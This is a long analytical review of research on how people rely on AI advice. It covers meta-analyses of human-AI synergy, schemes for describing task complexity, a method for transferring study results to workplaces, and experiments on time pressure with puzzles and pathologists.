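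We can roughly estimate how much the true effects vary by working backwards from the confidence interval. In *AutoAnalysis*, the average augmentation has a standard error of about 0.04 over 451 experiments. Multiplying this by the square root of 451 and removing the sampling error suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.8. If they were normally distributed around 0.53, about a quarter would be negative. This calculation is crude, and a few extreme experiments probably inflate the standard deviation. Still, the confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61 describes the average over past experiments and would be a very poor prediction for the next one.

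I² also includes every source of variation, so it does not measure between-task variance alone. The experiments differ in their participants, AI systems, interfaces and outcomes. Expressing effects as *g* adds some variation too. Some researchers in the 2024 sample estimated accuracy from 15 images and others from 500, and scores based on fewer images vary more by chance. Suppose that AI raises accuracy from 70% to 75% and that people's underlying ability has a standard deviation of 8 points. The same gain then corresponds to a *g* of about 0.35 with 15 images and 0.6 with 500.

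### Which findings recurred

The two averages are the most stable results. Average augmentation was positive and average synergy was negative in both meta-analyses, despite almost entirely different papers and a new generation of AI systems. This pattern was already familiar when *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) listed predicting reoffending, detecting deceptive reviews and predicting low blood oxygen among the tasks in which people improved with AI but seldom outperformed the AI alone.

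The size of the average benefit is less certain. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to show greater augmentation, which can happen when researchers or journals don't publish small studies with disappointing results. The fall in average synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 could be due to chance, and without the outlying experiments the 2026 figure is −0.20.

The findings about moderators, the study features associated with larger or smaller effects, were less consistent. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in augmentation or synergy between experiments with and without explanations, and suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention. In 2026, explanations were associated with significantly greater augmentation. Dividing the work between the person and the AI also became a significant moderator. The 2024 null result on dividing the work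 was weak evidence because only three experiments had tried a fixed division of separate sub-tasks.

The contrast over explanations has several possible causes. The word "explanation" may refer to different things in the two samples, since a paragraph written by a language model is a different intervention from a list of feature weights. Explanations might also make people follow the AI more often, as the richest display did in the used-car experiment, and this would increase augmentation wherever the AI is sufficiently better than they are. The contrast could also have arisen by chance, because *AutoAnalysis* tests many moderators separately without correcting for the number of tests, which is one reason Vaccaro and colleagues call those results exploratory.

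A reanalysis of the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the earlier null result combined situations in which participants were told the correct answer after each decision with situations in which they were not. When participants received explanations without this feedback, average synergy was −0.31. When they received both, it was +0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

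This pattern makes sense if people need feedback to find out when an explanation is misleading. But only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback, the positive estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, and no study varied feedback experimentally. Feedback also isn't always enough. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study saw the correct diagnosis after every case, and constant supporting explanations still lowered their accuracy.

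### Relative ability as a rival explanation

The moderator with the largest difference in the 2024 meta-analysis was whether people or the AI did better alone. Average synergy was +0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was better, a gap about twice as large as the one between creation and decision tasks. Perhaps the fake-review and bird tasks gave different results only because people are worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews and better at identifying birds. If so, results would be much easier to transfer. A hospital could measure the accuracy of its radiologists and its AI separately, then look up what happened in tasks with a similar difference in accuracy, whatever their subject.

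Vaccaro and colleagues use those two tasks to illustrate their proposed explanation. People who are better than the AI overall may also be better at judging when to trust their own answer, whereas people who are worse may not recognise which of the AI's answers are wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, AI helped people more when it performed better than they did. The AI did better mainly on decision tasks and performed about as well as people on creation tasks, so the apparent effect of task type could partly be an effect of relative ability. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best human-AI team. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's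 accuracy, and found no conclusive evidence that explanations helped.

The average synergy also depends on how often people were better than the AI at the task. If the overall synergy of −0.23 were a simple mixture of +0.46 (when people were better) and −0.54 (when the AI was better), people would have been better in about 31% of cases. If they had been better in 70% of cases, the average would have been +0.16. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that researchers tend to study tasks that AI can do well. The negative average may therefore reflect which tasks researchers chose as much as how people work with AI.

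However, some of the association between relative ability and synergy follows from how synergy is defined. Suppose that advice always raises people's accuracy by eight points. If people score 80% alone and the AI scores 73%, they reach 88% with advice, eight points above the better of the two. If they score 55% alone, they reach 63%, ten points below the AI. Synergy differs by 18 points between the two cases, although the advice helps equally in both. A strong association with synergy is therefore weak evidence that relative ability changes how people use advice. The association with augmentation is more informative, but it also partly reflects the fact that a more accurate AI gives more correct advice.

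The satellite task, which Vaccaro and colleagues leave out of their illustration, also fits the explanation poorly. People were 17 points better than the AI on the satellite images and only 8 points better on the birds, yet only the bird task showed a significant gain. One reason may be that people who are already right about 90% of the time have little room to improve. If so, predicting the result requires knowing how accurate people are on their own, as well as how they compare with the AI.

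Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases people and the AI get wrong. For example, people might be right on 80% of cases and the AI on 75%. If the AI is right only on cases that people also get right, choosing perfectly between the two answers would yield 80%, but it would yield 100% if the AI is right on every case that people get wrong. Two tasks can therefore have the same gap in accuracy but very different potential for synergy.

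### Why comparisons between studies cannot settle the matter

The relative ability of people and AI depends on the task, the participants and the AI system. Researchers tend to recruit doctors for medical tasks and crowd workers for tasks that need no training, and they usually choose or build an AI system to suit the task. Relative ability therefore explains a disagreement between a medical study and a hotel-review study no better than expertise or domain does.

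Even when a study uses the same design for two tasks, the tasks can differ in several ways at once. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, laypeople answered 67% of the science questions correctly without help, slightly below the AI's 71%, while doctors got 74% of their cases right, slightly above it. The harm from always showing supporting explanations in the diagnosis task could therefore come from the doctors' ability relative to the AI's, but it could equally come from their expertise, the medical content or the number of options. The number of options could matter because, when a person disagrees with the AI, one of them must be right if there are two options, but both may be wrong if there are four.

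Meta-analysts cannot easily separate these causes with statistics. In both of their meta-analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues examined each moderator in a separate regression, so a result for relative ability may partly reflect other factors that tend to accompany it. Combining the moderators in one model would help only if enough studies covered the unusual combinations, such as experts who are worse than the AI at a familiar task, or laypeople who are better than it at a medical one. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that their moderators interact, but had too few studies to detect it. A larger sample would still not account for differences that nobody recorded.

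Experiments can separate the causes by changing the AI while keeping the task the same. Srinivasan and Thomason did this with the science questions, using a second AI that was right only 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low helped most with this AI. This is evidence that an effect can change even when the domain, the questions and the type of participant stay the same. The second AI was both less accurate and more overconfident, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

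A fuller test would vary the AI's accuracy within each of several tasks. If relative ability is the whole explanation, an intervention should have similar effects wherever the accuracy gap between people and the AI is the same, whether they are judging birds or X-rays. If the effects differ even when the gap is the same, some other characteristic of the tasks must be responsible.

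## Describing tasks so that they can be compared

To find out which task characteristics change an intervention's effect, researchers need to describe tasks in terms that apply to both hotel reviews and hospital scans. Papers usually name the domain, such as medicine or criminal justice, but readers learn little from it about what people had to do. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) sorted the tasks from more than 80 papers by domain and judged this grouping "not useful for evaluating generalizability". Their medical category, for example, includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating clinical notes.

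The same task name can cover several different decisions. In the studies Lai and colleagues reviewed, predicting reoffending could mean judging whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years, whether a new arrest would be for a violent crime, or how likely the defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date before trial.

### Labels and properties

Research on human teams has the same problem and offers evidence on how well task labels predict results. *The Task Space* compares 15 existing schemes for classifying tasks and finds that they often conflict. One puts a crossword and an algebra problem in the same category because both have right answers, while another separates them because several words may seem to fit a crossword clue.

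The paper instead describes each task by 24 properties, such as whether it has an objectively correct answer and whether a group can usefully divide the work. Online workers rated nearly all of these properties for 102 tasks from published experiments. In a new experiment, 1,231 people worked on 20 of the tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. The main comparison was between a group's score and the best score among the same number of people working separately. Groups did between three times worse and 60% better, depending on the task and conditions.

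The researchers fitted statistical models to 15 of the tasks and used them to predict the results on the other five. A model given only each task's conventional category did no better than one given no information about the task. The model given all 24 properties had a typical error of 0.28, compared with 0.37 for the model based on categories.

A single category can include tasks whose answers are not equally easy to check. Making words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both count as generating ideas, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. Anyone can check whether a string of letters is a word, but it is hard to tell in advance whether an advertisement will attract clicks.

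This is indirect evidence about reliance on AI, because the participants worked with other people and the categories were types of activity, not domains. The test also used only five new tasks. The researchers calculated its margins of error by resampling data from those five, so the margins don't account for the choice of tasks, and another five might have given a noticeably different result.

The prediction was possible because the raters coded the properties without using the results. If we call a task difficult because people did badly on it with AI, we cannot use its difficulty to explain why they did badly. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) draws on a related distinction by Liu and Li between objective complexity, which researchers can quantify beforehand, and subjective complexity, which depends on the person doing the task. Researchers can still include subjective complexity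 in a task's description if they measure it separately, for example by asking a pilot group to do the task without AI.

### Cues, steps and changes

Robert Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) introduced a widely used scheme for coding complexity. Wood divides every task into products (what the person has to deliver), acts (what they must do to produce it) and information cues (the pieces of information they use). Component complexity depends on the number of distinct cues, coordinative complexity on how the acts fit together, and dynamic complexity on how much the cues or acts change along the way.

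Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, turned these three dimensions into counts for AI-assisted decisions. In their worked example, a participant predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The profile gives the defendant's race, gender, age, number of prior offences, charge, degree of the charge and days in custody. These seven items and the AI's prediction make eight cues. The participant makes a first decision, looks at the prediction and makes a final decision, which is three steps. Nothing changes during the task, so the third count is zero and the task scores (8, 3, 0).

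Salimzadeh and colleagues then applied the scheme to 127 papers on human-AI decision-making, published between January 2019 and August 2022. Few of the papers had considered complexity when designing their tasks, and they cite only three that did. In 67.7% of the studies, the researchers didn't state how high the stakes were. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found that only one of the studies it compares reported the task's complexity.

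The average task had 6.9 cues, with a standard deviation of 4.3. These figures must exclude the 12% of tasks that Salimzadeh and colleagues treat as outliers, which had between 24 and 132 cues, because including them would make the standard deviation at least 5.9. With the outliers, the average would be at least about 9. Some real decisions involve far more cues than that, since medical datasets can contain hundreds of variables.

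Tasks with the same name can also differ widely in their number of cues. Among the published examples, five studies of reoffending range from 8 to 132 cues. The study with 132 also asked about loan repayment and used scatter plots to show how the variables were related, so its participants faced a very different task from people reading a seven-line profile.

### Problems with the counts

The step count often reflects the length of the study. The coding rules count each case a participant judges as a separate step, so a study with 30 defendants scores 30 even if each decision is simple. A study of quality control in a glass factory scores 420 because participants answered 210 questions. Salimzadeh and colleagues point out that long sessions can cause mental fatigue, so the number of cases is worth recording. But that number describes the session, and comparing tasks requires the number of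 steps per decision, as in the worked example.

Cues are hard to count when they do not come as a list. Salimzadeh and colleagues had to revise their rules over 30 articles before they settled on them. The task with the lowest score has a single cue, although it asks participants to watch a video and judge whether a person's attention has drifted. A chest X-ray could also count as one cue, although it contains far more to examine than a defendant's profile.

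The scheme also counts explanations as cues, which is a more serious problem for reliance research. A list of the features that mattered most adds one cue, and a counterfactual explanation adds two, so showing a counterfactual would raise the reoffending example from 8 to 10. Some explanations let people alter a profile and see how the prediction changes, and the rules then count every possible combination of features. Seven features give 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, and subtracting the seven single features leaves a dynamic score of 120.

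These extra cues may well burden the reader, and Salimzadeh and colleagues are right that explanations can make a task more complex. But if the explanation is the intervention, its cues are part of the treatment. When a study has several conditions, the rules usually select the most complex one, so two studies of the same task can get different scores just because they tested different explanations. To compare the tasks, we should count only the cues people would see without the intervention.

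Combining the three counts into one number would also be difficult. Wood's overall score is a weighted sum, but it is unclear what the weights should be. Salimzadeh and colleagues keep the dimensions separate. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) did build a single score in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*. They had language models write 4,238 decision scenarios and added up sub-scores from four theories of complexity, including Wood's.

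Five language models that judged complexity independently agreed almost perfectly on the 44 scenarios that all of them rated. However, the combined score correlated strongly with text length (0.86), even after Doleh and colleagues accounted for whether a scenario was meant to be simple, moderate or complex. A wordy but easy decision might therefore get a high score. Time pressure is also only one component of the score, so two scenarios with the same score could give people very different amounts of time to decide.

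### When two tasks have the same number of cues

Salimzadeh and colleagues found that a clinical decision about children and a judgement about the nutritional content of food had equal component complexity. The clinical task requires extensive specialist knowledge and has high stakes, whereas anyone can attempt the nutrition task and little depends on the answer. There is no direct evidence that people rely on AI differently in these two tasks, but it would be reckless to transfer a result from one to the other just because they have the same number of cues.

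Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out stakes, since there is no obvious way to convert risk into cues or steps. Stakes are also awkward to code. The researchers describe the nutrition task as low-risk in their text but list nutrition prediction among the high-stakes tasks in one of their tables. A clear rule would have to specify whose loss counts, because an error may cost the participant a small bonus but do no harm to a patient who is fictional.

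Experimenters can vary the stakes while keeping the decision the same. In a study by Guttman and colleagues, participants decided whether to let people run software on company computers. In the high-stakes version, a hacker was targeting them, and in the low-stakes version, they could earn an invitation to a party. Other researchers have changed the payments for right and wrong answers.

Expertise is also missing from these descriptions. Both the training a task normally requires and the training the participants have matter. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and 45% used tasks that were not relevant to the participants' expertise. A medical task in such a study may be described in the same way as a hospital decision and still tell us little about doctors. Lai and colleagues add that high-risk tasks usually require expertise, so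 a comparison of existing tasks can easily confuse the effects of risk with those of expertise.

The scheme counts only the cues that people see, so it doesn't register missing information. If the reoffending profile omitted the number of prior offences, the task would score one point lower on component complexity, although the decision would probably be harder. Salimzadeh and colleagues say they cannot account for this because they don't know which features an informed decision requires. *The Task Space* instead asks raters whether a problem contains enough information to find a valid solution. These ratings are less precise than a count, but they do record whether information is missing.

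How easily people can check the AI's advice may matter more than any of the counts. People can readily check a suggested solution to an anagram, even a hard one, but they can't check a prediction about a defendant until much later. In *The Task Space*, having a demonstrably correct answer was the task property that contributed most to predicting whether groups outperformed individuals. This property plausibly matters for AI advice too, because people can reject wrong advice more reliably when they can verify it. However, the finding may not carry over, because teammates can discuss an answer with each other, whereas people shown an AI's advice often can't discuss it with the AI.

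Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks by where the correct answer comes from. In emulation tasks it comes from human judgement, as when people label the objects in a photograph, and the AI learns to imitate them. In discovery tasks it comes from events outside human judgement, such as whether a defendant was arrested again, and the AI may find patterns that people miss. People are very good at recognising everyday objects, an emulation task, but are often close to random guessing at spotting deceptive reviews, a discovery task. The distinction therefore gives an early indication of whether the person or the AI is likely to do better.

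Researchers can also set that advantage directly. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model and a person work together in a small maze. Each controlled one figure, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model decided whether to move its own or give the turn to the person. Li and colleagues varied the starting positions so that the person's route was two steps shorter than the model's, two steps longer, or the same length.

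Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. They gave the person the first turn in about 80% of games when the person was closer to the exit, but in at most 5% when the person was not. The fourth model, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, showed no such pattern. These results concern when an AI system involves a person, not how people rely on AI advice, and the four human players were among the paper's authors. The design is still useful because it changes who has the advantage while keeping the goal and the rules the same. A reliance experiment could do something similar by giving extra information to either the person or the AI.

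The table below lists these candidates and a few others. It is not exhaustive, but researchers can code each entry before they measure an intervention's effect.

| Characteristic | What to record in advance | How to vary it within a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Time limit relative to how long people take without one | Shorten the limit |
| Number of cues | Distinct pieces of information, without the intervention | Add or hide information |
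| Steps | Separate actions per decision | Split or combine stages |
| Change | Cues that change before the final answer | Update the case midway |
| Stakes | Cost of an error, and who bears it | Change the payments or the scenario |
| Expertise required | Training the decision normally takes | Use routine or specialist cases |
| Missing information | Raters' view of whether the cues are sufficient | Withhold an important cue |
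| Ease of checking | Time needed to verify an answer | Provide a reference source |
| Relative ability | Accuracy of people and AI, each working alone | Change the AI's accuracy |
| Source of the correct answer | Human judgement or later events | Often impossible |
| Answer options | Number of possible answers | Add or remove options |

The entry for time pressure uses a ratio because the same time limit can affect tasks differently. Twenty seconds may be plenty for a short hotel review but far too little for a patient's file.

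### From a description to a prediction

Once researchers know how an effect depends on a characteristic, they can adjust the result for a workplace where that characteristic is more or less common. Write *z* for a level of the characteristic, such as "under time pressure", and *w*(*z*) for the share of the relevant decisions in the target that are at that level. Then

effect in the target = Σ *w*(*z*) × effect at level *z*,

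where Σ means adding up over all the levels.

Suppose an intervention reduces overreliance by 14 percentage points without time pressure and by 4 points with it. In a workplace where 10% of decisions are made under time pressure, the predicted reduction is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 13 points. If 80% are made under time pressure, it is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6 points. A manager who requires a reduction of at least 8 points should adopt this hypothetical intervention if no more than 60% of decisions are made under time pressure.

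The weights in this example are simplified. Overreliance can occur only when the AI is wrong, so *w* should strictly be the share of the AI's errors that people encounter under time pressure. This equals the share of all decisions made under time pressure only if the AI is wrong at the same rate with and without it. Suppose that 10% of decisions are urgent and that the AI is wrong on 30% of those but only 10% of the rest. A quarter of its errors then occur in urgent decisions, and the predicted reduction falls from 13 points to 11.5.

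An experiment in which nobody was under time pressure would measure the 14-point reduction but not the 4-point one. Someone who applied its result to the workplace where 80% of decisions are hurried would expect more than twice the true benefit. Measuring how often staff are in a hurry would not correct the estimate, because the experiment did not test the intervention under time pressure. Researchers also cannot make the adjustment if time pressure varied during the study but they did not record it. If half the decisions were hurried, they would see an average reduction of 9 points and could not separate it into 14 and 4.

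The precision of a prediction also depends on how much data the study has at each level. If only a tenth of the data came from hurried decisions, the standard errors might be 2 points for the effect without time pressure and 6 points for the effect with it. Even if we knew the weights exactly, the prediction would then have a standard error of about 1.9 points for the workplace with 10% hurried decisions and about 4.8 points for the workplace with 80%, almost as large as the predicted effect there.

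This calculation assumes that no unmeasured difference between the study and the target changes the intervention's effect at any given level of the characteristic. Suppose the intervention works by prompting people to check a database, and hurried staff at the new workplace have no access to one. Its effect under time pressure might then be zero, in which case the total reduction would be 2.8 points instead of the predicted 6. The manager could not detect this error from the calculation alone.

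Describing tasks by more characteristics makes the assumption more plausible but requires more data. Five characteristics with two levels each give 32 combinations, and the formula needs an effect and a weight for every combination that occurs in the target. Researchers need fewer estimates if they also assume that the characteristics act separately, for instance that time pressure weakens the intervention equally whether the stakes are high or low, but the data may contradict this added assumption.

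Researchers can test a description by using it to predict the effect on a task they have not yet studied and then running the experiment. *The Task Space* proposes using failed predictions to improve the list of properties. If two tasks have the same description but clearly different results, the description probably lacks a property that matters.

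## Time pressure

Several research groups have run reliance experiments under time pressure. Their results matter for transfer because participants in reliance studies can usually take as long as they like, while many people who use AI advice at work cannot. But the experiments impose time pressure through different procedures, which may not have the same effect.

### Four ways to hurry people

With a hard deadline, participants can no longer answer, or no longer see the case, once the time runs out. A displayed timer shows a limit but doesn't enforce it. Paying for speed rewards people who finish sooner but sets no limit. Online studies often do a little of this by accident, since someone who gets a flat fee for a fixed number of cases earns more per hour by rushing. Paying for correct answers, by contrast, raises the stakes and may well slow people down. Researchers can also shorten a single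 stage of the decision, such as the time for studying a case before the advice appears or the time for reconsidering afterwards.

A time limit in seconds is hard to interpret without knowing the task. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) treats 15 seconds per decision as low pressure and 4 seconds as high. The high-pressure limit was 10 seconds in the pathology experiment described below and 60 seconds in a set of logic puzzles.

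### Why pressure could raise or lower reliance

People with less time to check advice may accept more of it, including advice they would have rejected after a closer look. Time pressure could also increase reliance through anchoring. When people estimate something, they often start from the first answer they encounter and adjust away from it, which takes effort. If that answer is the AI's advice and time is short, they may stop adjusting too early and end up with an estimate too close to the advice.

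However, people also need time to consider advice, especially when it contradicts them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants answered once alone and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. They spent about half as long on the second answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They also spent longer on the second answer when they had spent longer on the first, so a fixed time limit would probably interfere most with the cases they found hardest. Someone who has already answered and has no time to consider a conflicting suggestion can keep the first answer.

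Anchoring also predicts this, because the person now starts from their own answer. It can therefore raise reliance when the advice comes first and lower it when the person answers first.

There is some direct evidence that time affects anchoring on AI advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues had people predict students' performance with an AI's help and found that allowing more time made them anchor less on its predictions. But Zong and Guo found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring in an experiment on consumers' price judgments, which didn't involve AI.

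### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, ran the most detailed experiments on this question. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, for example that brain fog leads to low blood pressure and that low blood pressure together with thirst, bloating and migraine calls for tranquilizers. Two of the medicines could be correct. The one that treated more of the symptoms earned one point, the other earned half a point, and the rest earned nothing. A participant who took the time could work out the answer from the information on the screen, without any medical knowledge.

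The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also named a symptom that supported its choice. One group saw this advice together with the puzzle. Another answered first, then saw the advice and could revise. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice. A fourth, smaller group never received advice.

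Swaroop and colleagues count a participant's answer as overreliance if it matches the AI's and is not the best one. This is broader than following wrong advice, because about half of the AI's recommendations that weren't the best were still acceptable medicines. A person in a hurry might sensibly settle for one of those, and the published rates don't separate these cases from real mistakes.

The researchers created time pressure by displaying two timers, one for the whole block of puzzles and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned orange, then red, then went into negative numbers, but participants could carry on. Blocks without timers lasted just as long, so the experiments tested the effect of displaying a time limit rather than of reducing the total time.

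In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted that the timers would increase overreliance when the advice came first. Overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). However, people who started without timers behaved differently in their later untimed block than in their first, and worked faster. The researchers suspected that the time pressure had changed how people approached the puzzles from then on.

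They therefore ran a second experiment with 316 new participants, who each did one 20-minute block with or without timers. Each cell in the table gives the average without timers, then the average with them.

| Format | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
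| Random mix | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

This time, overreliance on advice that was shown first rose by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). The average score hardly fell, partly because the AI gave suboptimal advice on only about 40% of puzzles. An 18-point increase on those puzzles affected about 7 in 100 decisions, and some of those decisions still earned half a point.

The timers also changed how the formats compared. Without them, the three formats with advice were similar in speed, score and overreliance. With them, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two groups and overrelied more. As a rough estimate from the averages, a participant working for 20 minutes without timers would earn about 12 points with either advice first or advice after a first answer. With timers, the totals would be about 22 and 17, respectively. A designer who tested these two formats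 without timers would see no reason to prefer either one. Under time pressure, people treat more aliens when they see the advice first, but they catch more of the AI's poor recommendations when they give their own answer first.

It is less certain that the timers increased overreliance more in one format than in the other. The increases were 18 and 8 points, and given the published standard errors, the 10-point difference could be due to chance.

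Without timers, people who got the advice first on only some of their puzzles overrelied on it more than people who got it first on all of them (p = 0.001). Noti and Chen had earlier found a similar "scarcity effect" in another task. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

An exploratory analysis also divided participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles with timers, those who overrelied more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who overrelied less scored about the same either way, and answering first only slowed them down. The average effect of an advice format under time pressure may therefore depend on how many people of each kind a study recruits.

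### When the pressure ends

If people keep their hurried habits after the timers disappear, the first experiment would have underestimated the effect of pressure. About half the participants began with timers and the rest without, and the blocks then alternated, so only one in four of the blocks without timers came before the participant had experienced any pressure. If the habits persisted completely, participants would behave in the other three as they did with timers, and the measured effect would be only a quarter of the true one. A quarter of 18 points is 4.5, close to the 5 points that Swaroop and colleagues measured. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the match may be a coincidence, but the two experiments need not contradict each other.

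Practice is the obvious alternative explanation. People get faster at puzzles as they do more of them, and the first experiment had no comparison group that did all four blocks without timers. Swaroop and colleagues have some further evidence for their view. Overreliance in the first block predicted overreliance in the remaining three among people who began with timers (a correlation of roughly 0.36), but not among those who began without them (roughly 0.07). However, with 59 people in the first group and 41 in the second, chance could produce a gap of that size.

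In the second experiment, overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted overreliance in the last ten even among people who never saw a timer, so practice alone doesn't seem to change who overrelies. This makes the time-pressure explanation somewhat more likely but doesn't prove it. The result comes from repeated blocks of one task, so it doesn't show whether overreliance carries over to a different task.

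Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning each person to one level of pressure, which requires more participants. If they vary pressure within each person, they can at least analyse the first block separately.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested experts on a familiar task. Its 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, all worked with tissue samples. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. After 7.5 seconds, the software blurred the image and any AI advice, but participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended. The procedure therefore came close to enforcing a limit on viewing time, but it did not limit the time for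 answering.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved toward the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

Someone who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and changes their answer to 50% gets a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a regression on the same data to estimate how much weight people gave to the AI's number and to their own first estimate. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring on the AI.

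However, giving more weight to advice isn't necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that people should generally move about halfway toward well-intentioned, independent advice, and the pathologists came closer to that point under pressure. When they worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 percentage points without the countdown to 15.3 with it. With the AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points. People have good reason to rely more on the AI when their own judgment becomes less accurate.

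Another problem is that the score counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, although experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A pathologist who ignored the AI's estimate of 60% and happened to change their own from 40% to 30% would still score 0.25. If hurried estimates are less consistent, the score can rise under pressure even if people pay no more attention to the AI. The regression has a similar weakness. A noisier first estimate predicts the final one less well, so the regression may shift some of its weight to the AI's estimate. The experiment didn't include a second round without AI, which would have shown how much estimates change on their own.

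The consequences of wrong advice are even less clear. For Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, a judgment was correct if it put the tumour cells on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a DNA test. They counted the cases in which someone had been correct alone and became wrong after wrong advice. There were 19 such cases among the 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 among the 280 without it. (This rate of about 7% is a share of all judgments, so it is not comparable to the overreliance rates for the alien puzzles.)

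In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made the errors more severe but not more frequent. However, there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied a lot, so the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, which is weak evidence that pressure made the errors more severe.

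Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it resembles one's own opinion. Under pressure, the distance between a person's final estimate and the AI's number depended less on how far apart the two had been at the start, and the slope of this relationship fell from 0.65 to 0.56. But a person who always moved 35% of the way toward the advice would produce a slope of 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would produce 0.56, so the change may be the same increase in reliance measured in another way. They recognise that always moving the same share of the way could produce such a slope, and they ran a further analysis to show that confirmation bias exists, but they did not repeat that analysis with and without time pressure.

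### Too little time to look or too little time to reconsider

With both the puzzles and the pathology images, time pressure applied to the whole decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time participants had to study a problem and give a first answer, and the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion and give a final answer. One task required spatial reasoning and the other required estimating the number of objects.

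Giving people less time to study the problem had different effects in the two tasks. It didn't consistently increase reliance, even though people have less reason to defend a hasty first answer. Giving them less time to consider the AI's suggestion had a more consistent effect, generally making them less likely to follow it.

Cao and colleagues also found that people tended to stick with their first answers and acted more independently when a task engaged them in logical reasoning. This might help explain why the tasks differed. People can roughly estimate the number of dots in a crowd at a glance, but they may have no answer at all if they are interrupted partway through a chain of reasoning. But spatial reasoning and counting also differ in many other ways.

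These experiments fit the idea that time pressure makes people more likely to give whichever answer they already have in mind. In the alien puzzles that showed advice first, that was the AI's answer. The pathologists were in much the same position, because they saw the AI's number along with the image and had given their own estimates two weeks earlier. Cao and colleagues' participants had just committed to their own answer and, with little time to reconsider, kept it.

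The result for alien-puzzle participants who answered first fits less well, because they also overrelied somewhat more with timers, not less, although the increase was small and uncertain. The timers hurried both their first answer and their revision, and the two effects may have worked against each other. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to use a single task and vary both whether the advice comes before or after the first answer and which stage is hurried.

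Earlier research on automated aids is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues in which time limits made people depend more on automation, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less when time was critical. Some of this disagreement might come from the order of the advice or from which stage of the task was short of time. Researchers can check both before attributing the disagreement to the domain.

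### Using an untimed result where people are in a hurry

The most consistent result is that people perform better with AI advice than without it, even under time pressure, and the benefit may grow. In the second alien experiment, showing the advice first raised the average score by 11 points without timers and by 23 with them. In the pathology experiment, the AI reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 with it. Neither increase is clearly larger than chance could produce, but in both tasks hurrying hurt the performance of people who worked alone more than that of people with advice. An experiment without time pressure could therefore underestimate both the benefit of advice and the amount of overreliance in a busy workplace.

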